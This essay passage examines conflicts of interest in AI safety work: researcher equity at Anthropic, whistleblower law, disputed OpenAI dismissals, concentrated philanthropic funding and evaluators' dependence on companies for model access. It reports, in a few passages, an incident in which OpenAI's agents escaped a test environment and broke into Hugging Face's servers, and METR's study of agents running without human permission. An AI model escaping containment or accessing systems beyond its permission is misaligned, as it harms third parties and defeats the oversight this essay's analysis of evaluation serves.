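Carlsmith wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic and with its shares losing value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all. The commenter thought people in such jobs should take the basic precaution of making sure they won't lose a huge sum if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe.

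Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first premise, that a safety judgement is worth little unless the person making it is free to recommend stopping. The second premise, that such a recommendation would lower the company's value, is plausible for a long delay or an abandoned model, but much less so for a fault that engineers can fix in a week. Shareholders also have some interest in avoiding disasters, but they bear only part of the losses and can sell before a slow harm becomes obvious.

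The argument also requires that the prospect of losing money can distort what people do. Carlsmith agreed that it can, either by biasing how someone reads the evidence or by leading someone who reads it correctly to prefer the outcome that pays. An Anthropic employee with equity doubted that it affected them much, and reported hardly ever thinking about the shares when arguing internally for commercially costly decisions. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which the evidence on motivated reasoning supports. The employee accepted that outsiders had little reason to believe the self-report, but considered social surroundings and a secure, high-status job much bigger sources of bias. Even if they are, the shares could still cause bias, and the other pressures would need addressing too.

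Financial bias also depends on ambiguity. Few people would knowingly risk a catastrophe for money, so equity might not matter if the danger were always obvious. The original critic expected that it would seldom be obvious, in any particular case, that human survival was at stake or that a given action would help. When the evidence is that ambiguous, honourable people can rationalise a convenient choice. This seems the best-supported part of the argument, because the field has few settled tests.

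Most of the disagreement is about the remaining premise, that removing the equity would do more good than harm. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff had to accept much lower pay than their colleagues, some strong researchers would work on making models more capable instead. This is a serious objection to a pay cut, but a company could pay the same total in cash. No realistic salary at a young company could match the gains from early shares, so Anthropic's first employees would have found cash a poor substitute. The difference should be smaller for people who join now that the company is worth around $1 trillion.

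Some employees also point to donations in response. Carlsmith gave some weight to how much he could donate, as well as to his own security, freedom and family, and one Anthropic employee reported having made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. A pledge reduces the donor's personal gain from a higher share price, but the donor may still want the price to rise so that the charity receives more.

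Equity could also help safety-minded people keep their influence. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Adam Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, whose wife Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, whether they would convert her equity into cash. Karnofsky replied that she did not plan to sell all of it, partly because it carried important voting rights. That is a reasonable argument for a founder with a large stake, but it does not apply to a researcher with $5 million in equity, who would own about 0.00045 percent of the company.

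Ordinary shareholders might gain a different kind of influence. One commenter suggested that a call for caution is more persuasive to colleagues when the speaker will lose money along with them. The commenter thought outsiders would put more trust in someone without shares, because outsiders struggle to tell what benefits the company and often suspect that even warnings about extinction are good for business.

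### Divestment, cash and fixed-value awards

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for the time being and to reconsider if his role or the situation changed. But his holding would probably grow along with his influence, so he would be deciding whether to give up the shares when they could bias him most.

Selling the shares is the simplest remedy, and Anthropic's listing makes it much more practical. But employees keep receiving new grants, and the lock-up delays some sales. Insider trading law can also prevent a sale. A researcher who has just discovered a serious fault may know something that would move the share price, and she generally can't sell until it is public. She would do better to sell on a schedule she set in advance. The critic of Carlsmith's decision also favoured selling shares in other AI companies, but considered this less urgent because staff have most influence over their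 own employer's value.

Safety staff who are paid in cash instead of shares don't have to keep selling shares. Giving 300 evaluators an extra $1 million each in place of shares would cost a company $300 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Large companies can afford this. However, the evaluators would keep any shares they already own and would still depend on the company for their salaries.

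A fixed-value award is a compromise in which the company promises shares worth, say, $400,000 on a certain date and calculates the number of shares on that day. If the price has fallen by 10 percent, the employee receives more shares, and she can sell them immediately. This saves the company cash and removes most of her interest in the share price, although she still needs the company to survive. The company could also offer to exchange existing shares for a fixed sum, but few people might accept. Anyone who had exchanged shares at $83 would have missed a gain of nearly 11 percent by December 4.

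These remedies make the most sense for the small group whose approval a release requires. Members of that group should have no equity, or only fixed-value awards, with total pay that matches their colleagues'. For a researcher with a 1 percent chance of being decisive, it would probably be enough to disclose her shares and have someone who owns none check her work. Founders and chief executives are the hardest case, because they have the largest stakes and are the least likely to give them up. Outside review of their decisions is more realistic than expecting them to sell.

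### Contracts that punished criticism

The clearest case of equity discouraging criticism was OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which at the time were their main chance to sell their equity.

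Such a clause gives a former employee a much stronger financial reason to stay silent than a possible fall in the share price does. Someone with $5 million in vested shares would have risked all of it by speaking, compared with an expected loss of $5,000 in the earlier example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

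After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the clause from its exit documents and released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. A stock market listing should weaken this pressure further, since former employees can sell vested shares once any lock-up ends.

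### Whistleblower law

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a specific law forbids it. The most relevant such law for AI safety is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. Companies may not retaliate against them or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

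The protection is narrow. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It would probably not protect a researcher whose manager had shelved a study of emotional dependence on chatbots, or someone who took a concern to a journalist. The act also does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients of disclosures.

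The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic researcher who believed that the company was misleading investors about safety might now have a federal claim. In 2025, US senators from both parties proposed a federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

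### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

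OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not published the details.

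The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

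Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which account is right. An AI company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and safety researchers aren't exempt from its rules. But a rule about sensitive information gives managers wide discretion if the people who break it never learn exactly what they did wrong. Both sides have an interest in being believed, since the company needs to recruit researchers and the researchers need to find work.

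The effect on remaining staff depends only partly on who is right. The letter describes current employees as afraid to speak up. The people making this claim have a grievance, but fear would be a natural reaction to seeing colleagues dismissed without a public explanation. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe has a reason to say less in all of them. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing secrets by letting an independent person review the evidence and publish a conclusion, and by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators.

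### Researchers who resigned

Some researchers leave before any such dispute arises. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters calling for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Three former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

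Resignations like Coxon's show that some employees speak out despite high pay. They are also informative because former employees have seen things that outsiders haven't. Giving up unvested shares is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still misjudge the danger.

Former employees also have secondary interests. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so public concern about those companies may benefit his work. These interests don't make either man's criticism wrong,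 but readers should know about them, just as they should know about a company researcher's shares.

Public critics are also a poor guide to what other employees think. Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff, and the few who resign in protest reveal little about how many colleagues share their fears but stay, perhaps for the money or because they hope to improve the company from inside. Others may have seen the same evidence and concluded that the critics are mistaken, but they have little reason to say so publicly.

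## Concentrated philanthropy and funders' ties to AI companies

Many researchers who study AI safety outside AI companies work at nonprofits that depend on grants, which can compromise their independence in two ways. First, a funder that provides most of the field's money could end a line of research by losing interest in it, even if the funder had no ties to AI companies. Second, a funder with a stake in a company its grantees study, even a small donor with shares in OpenAI, could prefer grantees who are less critical of that company. Critics of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, raise both concerns and often use evidence of one as if it proved the other.

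### How much of the money comes from one funder

By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the roughly $570 million that donors gave in 2025, or 72 percent. Leaving out its fund for other catastrophic risks lowers that share only to 69 percent. Adding the British and American government institutes to the total, at about $143 million a year, lowers it from 72 to 57 percent, and counting the companies' spending on their own safety teams would lower it further. If the forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient Giving's share of donations will fall to 54 percent.

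The unsigned newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) gives a lower figure of 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding, citing $336 million in grants since 2017. That total must be too low, since Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 alone. The article also describes the same $336 million as the organisation's total giving to all causes since 2011, but Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $8 billion since 2014.

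Redwood Research, which tests whether companies' safety methods work, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop probably overstates Redwood's difficulties, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. But only an organisation with very few donors could have accounts like these. Coefficient Giving has since promised Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood was also one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. One donor's decision therefore helped determine who was available to investigate the break-in.

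Few people make these grant decisions. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million that year. After Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research complained that the field has "effectively one big funder". He has a rejected applicant's grievance, but the funding figures support his complaint, since anyone the main funder refused in 2025 had less than a third of the field's philanthropic money left to apply for.

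### What the main donor will not pay for

Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, but its donors decide what to fund. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work that some Coefficient Giving staff wanted to support, including research on whether AI systems might be conscious, many Republican-leaning think tanks, and organisations linked to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Much of AI safety research grew out of that community.

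Moskovitz explained part of this decision in online comments. He objected to the rationalists' habit of discussing ideas without regard to their social context, and thought it made room for things he didn't want to support. He wrote that he could not control the norms of the effective altruism movement, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He added that many of the organisation's staff disagreed with him.

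None of this was related to his shares in Anthropic. Donors are entitled to their preferences, but this one left some organisations looking for a new source for most of their income. It would have mattered little in a field with ten funders of similar size.

A member of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team has argued that the effect on conservative groups is small. The team refers promising proposals to other donors, and says that good proposals from the right are scarcer than the money to fund them. Critics reply that the other donors are much smaller and turn down many of these referrals. The scarcity is also hard to interpret, because founders who expect a refusal may never write a proposal.

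The law also limits what Good Ventures, the field's main donor, can support. American private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face tight restrictions on funding lobbying, so Good Ventures can fund a study of a dangerous model much more easily than a campaign to ban it. These limits help set the field's agenda, though nobody in the field chose them.

### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

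Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and served as a non-voting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million and said it had moved to a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns.

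A much larger figure for the stake now circulates. In a widely used version, Bass (2026) wrote on X that the stake belongs to Good Ventures, grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. That growth roughly matches the rise in Anthropic's valuation, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to close to $1 trillion at the last private price before the listing. An increase of about 16 times would turn $500 million into $8 billion.

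That calculation assumes that the original $500 million was accurate and that the nonprofit has sold nothing. It also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of each holder's fraction as a company issues new shares. But the offer price in November was about 40 percent above the last private price. A stake worth several billion dollars is therefore plausible, but $7.7 billion is an extrapolation, and nobody has publicly confirmed that Good Ventures holds it.

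Stock market filings may not reveal a funder's stake in an AI company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company's voting structure in detail. But American rules require a prospectus to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares or are selling in the offering. An $8 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be 0.8 percent of the company.

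The transfer removed most of the couple's personal financial interest, but the nonprofit may still have one. Suppose it holds $8 billion in shares and gives away a tenth of their value each year, all to AI safety. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cut its grants by $80 million a year. If a critical report had a 1 percent chance of causing such a fall, the expected loss would be $800,000 a year, spread over every organisation it supports, which gives any one evaluator only a weak reason to soften a report.

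An evaluator who annoyed the donor could lose a whole grant, which is a much stronger reason to treat Anthropic gently. But Moskovitz does not seem to want that. He told the Times in a statement that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Grantees who publicly agree have little to fear from him. Grantees and their readers would still have more reason for confidence if the couple named the nonprofit and said whether its money pays for safety research.

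### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and has been an observer on its board. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended about $150 million in grants since 2019. No reliable public figure exists for his current holding in Anthropic.

Tallinn, who has explained his approach more fully than most investors, describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders were prominent enough to raise the money elsewhere, so his refusal to invest would not have stopped them. He also gives more when he is richer, and thinks his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should do best. This makes the shares a hedge against rapid AI progress.

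He concedes that investing can look like approval and says this made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the same circles, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for this reason. A critic added that owning shares makes it socially harder to criticize the company later.

Hedging is a reasonable argument for owning the shares, but it does not make the donor any more independent. The hedge makes the donor richest when Anthropic is most successful, which is also when outsiders most need to examine the company. Tallinn could reduce this conflict without giving up the hedge by holding a broad fund of technology shares instead, though the fund would gain less if Anthropic in particular did well.

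SaferAI is a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on its rating method. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, which is consistent with these ties having influenced it. But it has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7, which favouritism would not easily explain. Anthropic might rank first because the other companies manage risk even less well. An organisation without these ties could apply SaferAI's published criteria to the same companies and see whether the order changed.

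### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky's career connects the largest funder with two of the companies its grantees study. He co-founded Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. That was more than three times one estimate of total AI safety spending that year, although OpenAI received the money over several years and did much more than safety research. Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

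The grant was meant to buy influence over how OpenAI handled safety as well as to pay for research. The two organisations already had close personal ties. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant, so readers could take them into account, but they could not tell from the disclosure whether an applicant without such ties would have received $30 million for the same proposal.

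The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, with Daniela as president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, continued to help run the field's largest funder. This was the most serious conflict of interest in his career, because his household stood to gain from the success of a company that his organisation's grantees were starting to examine. He moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, in 2024, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety.

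*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has influenced grants by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It also claims that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but Coefficient Giving has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Since Karnofsky no longer works there, any influence would have to come through friends and former colleagues. Joe Carlsmith also moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, and current grantmakers who hope to do the same have a reason not to offend the company.

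### FTX and the OpenAI Foundation

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a major investor in Anthropic and, through its charitable arm, briefly a major funder of AI safety. It invested $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost about $32 million a year in expected grants. Some people had left secure jobs to start projects with this money. Administrators later sold Anthropic shares for $884 million to help repay FTX's customers.

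The damage to grantees came from relying on one donor, whose fortune turned out to rest on fraud. It would have been as bad if FTX had never invested in Anthropic or any other AI company, so a policy that barred funders from owning AI shares would not have helped. Reserves, several donors and payment in advance might have protected grantees better.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a far larger stake than any other funder in the field. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit would receive shares worth over $100 billion, and it ended up with about a quarter of the company. If investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion, a 1 percent fall in that valuation would cost the foundation more than $2 billion, over eight times the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give for AI safety and resilience in 2026.

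An evaluator who tests ChatGPT with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation is working for the product's owner. The foundation could argue that its duty to the public gives it more need than anyone for accurate bad news. A well-run board would want to know about a fault, but it could still want to keep the fault private. The foundation's grants would be safest if they funded work on subjects far from OpenAI's products, or if the contracts left publication entirely to the grantee.

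### The money expected after the listings

Anthropic's stock market listing in November could bring in far more money than all these donors have given. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its staff and its founders have promised. Their promises come to roughly $250 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 a share ($ billion) | Status |
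|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Company has contributed the shares; no timetable for spending |
| Employees' pledges | 20 | Estimate; most holders cannot sell or give away most shares until spring 2027 |
| Company's match for those pledges | 46 | Estimate |
| Seven founders' pledges | 112 | Not legally binding |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Many of these shares will pass through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. The donor gets the tax benefit immediately, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a charity.

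The founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says the recipients and dates are undecided. The pledges' value depends on the share price. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued them at $37.8 billion, a third of the present figure.

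Giving the shares away would greatly reduce the founders' financial interest in Anthropic but would not necessarily reduce their control. Together they hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder keeps a say over the special share's votes by retaining just 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore become one of the largest donors to AI safety while still helping to run a company that the grantees examine.

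The Public Benefit Fund is even closer to Anthropic, whose *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary. The company says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's grants would not count as arm's-length funding unless an independent body chose the recipients. Anthropic has promised more details about how the fund will be governed.

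Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from across the AI industry to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion. Both are rough estimates of what people intend to give, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

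Most of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health, animal welfare and help for workers displaced by AI. But AI safety is a small field, and 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion would give it $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's total for all donors in 2026.

### Whether the money will favour its source

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay that describes a cycle in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they donate to organisations that evaluate those same companies. Organisations then grow if their work is compatible with the companies carrying on, but not if they conclude that the companies should stop. This is the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner describe, except that the funders are thousands of employees rather than one drug company. It can happen without Anthropic's staff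 demanding flattering research, which most critics of these pledges don't expect them to do.

The cycle works only if the donors tend to have similar views. They probably do to some extent, because someone who thinks nobody should build frontier AI is unlikely to apply for a job building it, and years among like-minded colleagues may reinforce the views they share. Some employees are openly uneasy about the company, but donors don't all have to agree for their shared views to affect which groups get funded. If 80 percent of the new money went to technical research on making models safer and 20 percent went to groups that want a halt, the technical groups would receive four times as much, even if no donor had acted improperly.

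For money to explain a bias in grantmaking, the donor must also still have a financial interest after making the gift, and often the donor won't. Once a donor-advised fund sells its Anthropic shares and holds cash, the share price no longer affects how much it can give. The donor's beliefs and friendships remain, and these could produce the same pattern of grants. Selling the shares quickly is therefore a good remedy for the financial conflict, but it does little to stop the donor from choosing congenial grantees.

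People who own no shares in an AI company can still have a financial interest in it if their salaries depend on donations from its staff. The director of a nonprofit that expects a large gift from Anthropic employees has a reason to be polite about the company even before the money arrives. One Anthropic employee argued that giving up personal equity would barely change their incentives, because colleagues' shares would fund the causes they care about anyway. The employee thought most readers of an AI safety forum were in the same position. The argument overstates the conflict of interest, since hoping that a good cause will receive money is closer to a belief than to a financial stake.

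### The MisAnthropic Statement

An open letter published on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, provides some evidence about this kind of pressure. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for caution to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed the letter by the following evening.

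The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced its support for the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that month that some groups had backed the statement in private but feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and funders cannot answer it by pointing to grants they renewed.

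The claim is plausible, but there are other ways to explain what Hendrycks heard. People who tell a campaigner they agree with him may just be avoiding an argument. A group may accept the criticism and still think it unfair to single out one company. "Relationships" could also mean friendships or access to Anthropic's models, which would be soft capture rather than pressure from donors. Hendrycks also has interests of his own, since he wants the statement to look more popular than its list of names suggests and has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

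Some of the signatories had a lot to lose if the field's main donor punished criticism of Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety itself got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. These examples are reassuring, but people with secure grants risk less by speaking out, and the list can't show who was too frightened to sign. Moskovitz has made similar criticisms himself, so fear of losing future gifts from Anthropic's employees seems a more likely motive for silence than fear of Coefficient Giving.

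The list also includes people who might gain from Anthropic's embarrassment. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points to another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who champions faster AI development. Such people can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading while disagreeing completely about the danger of AI. An anonymous survey asking AI safety organisations whether they had considered signing, and why they did or did not sign, would be better evidence about fear than either Hendrycks's account or the signatures.

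### What could limit the influence

Having more donors would help most with the problem of dependence. Coefficient Giving has publicly asked for them. It estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own next grant, because they include work that Good Ventures won't fund. In a public discussion in July, which Pollard quotes, Berger said he did not expect his organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as giving grows.

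Adding donors reduces the field's dependence on any one person more than it reduces its financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each have a major donor or an endowment with a stake in an AI company, and together they account for about 71 percent of the money Manifund expects for 2026. That percentage overstates the problem, because Moskovitz made his original fortune at Facebook and Coefficient Giving also has other donors. Still, if ten new funders all got their wealth from Anthropic, the field would become more dependent on Anthropic's share price, and all ten would have less to give if that price halved.

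Using separate grantmakers can make a donor's influence over grant decisions less direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to state how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and a computer program combines their answers into proposed grants. An applicant whom one recommender dislikes can still be funded on another's recommendation. However, the donors still influence the results because they choose how much weight each recommender gets. The system also can't protect an applicant from a prejudice that all the recommenders share.

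Government money doesn't depend on a donor's shares, but it isn't entirely separate from private money. Some of the British Alignment Project's budget comes from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy was a partner in a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation. Ministers also have interests of their own, such as attracting AI companies to their country. Public funds are most useful as an alternative for researchers whom private donors have refused, because public bodies have different reasons for rejecting applications.

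Some evaluators have chosen their donors with this problem in mind. METR, which tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, deliberately reduced its reliance on the field's usual funders, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Bass nevertheless describes METR as on Anthropic's payroll, because organisations that fund it would suffer if Anthropic failed. That reasoning would apply to almost everyone in the field. However, METR still needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, regardless of who funds it.

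Grants to critics are the most direct evidence that funders tolerate criticism, and there are many such grants. Coefficient Giving's staff once compiled a list of their colleagues and grantees who had criticised frontier AI companies. The list contained errors, such as including two journalists at a publication the organisation had never funded. It also could not show whether criticism carried a penalty, because its compilers had looked only for critics. Testing for a penalty would require taking every grantee whose grant came up for renewal, recording what each had published about Anthropic and OpenAI, and comparing how often critics and other grantees received more money. Coefficient Giving already holds most of the records and could give them to an outside researcher before the new money arrives, to establish a baseline for later comparison.

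## Dependence on companies for model access, compute and permission to publish

METR can choose its donors, but it needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's unreleased models. This dependence is a form of soft capture because it gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even when METR takes no money from it.

Outside researchers may need several things from a company, and some are much harder to replace than others.

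| What the researcher needs | Who can withdraw it | What withdrawal would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | The developer | The chance to find a fault before the public meets it |
| Internal records and staff interviews | The developer | Evidence about training and internal use that exists nowhere else |
| Free usage | The developer or a cloud provider | The full price of every test, or a smaller study |
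| Exemption from the terms of service | The developer | Her account, and perhaps her protection from a lawsuit |
| Clearance to publish | The developer | Months of finished work |

If a company stops providing free usage, researchers can pay for it with a grant, but they can't buy the company's internal records. Needing the company's permission to publish is the most awkward dependence, because the company decides after seeing the result.

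### How evaluators describe the pressure

The best evidence of soft capture comes from METR's own account of its work. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needs strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

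Dropping a weak and irrelevant claim is good practice, provided that flattering claims are held to the same standard. A more serious concession was that any company could leave the exercise silently before it had approved the release of its information. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, five of them have serious problems, and four of those five leave when they see what it is likely to report. The public would then read about six companies, only one of which had serious problems, and the report could still be accurate. METR names four participants, but readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left.

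METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR has also publicly criticized a company it depends on. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting, among other things, to its reliance on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). Soft capture, at least at METR, seems to affect marginal decisions about tone, comparisons and redactions more than the main findings.

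Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability. This is reasonable because a casual remark from someone with inside access could reveal a secret, but it also means that the outsiders who know most about the companies are among the least free to compare them.

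Older contracts, excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), were stricter and required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. They classed both the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor might have needed permission even to explain the restrictions. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered all its assessors payment or free usage, which some declined, and never made payment depend on the results. That rule is sensible, but assessors may still want to please the company in the hope of another contract.

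### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do its worst damage inside the company, where the danger depends on how well staff monitor it. Apollo stood to gain the access it was recommending, but its point about timing is sound.

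The break-in made this dependence a public issue. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that engineers can repair a weakness before criminals exploit it. Without a firm deadline, though, a company could use the delay to postpone an embarrassing report.

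At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

### What the agreements allow

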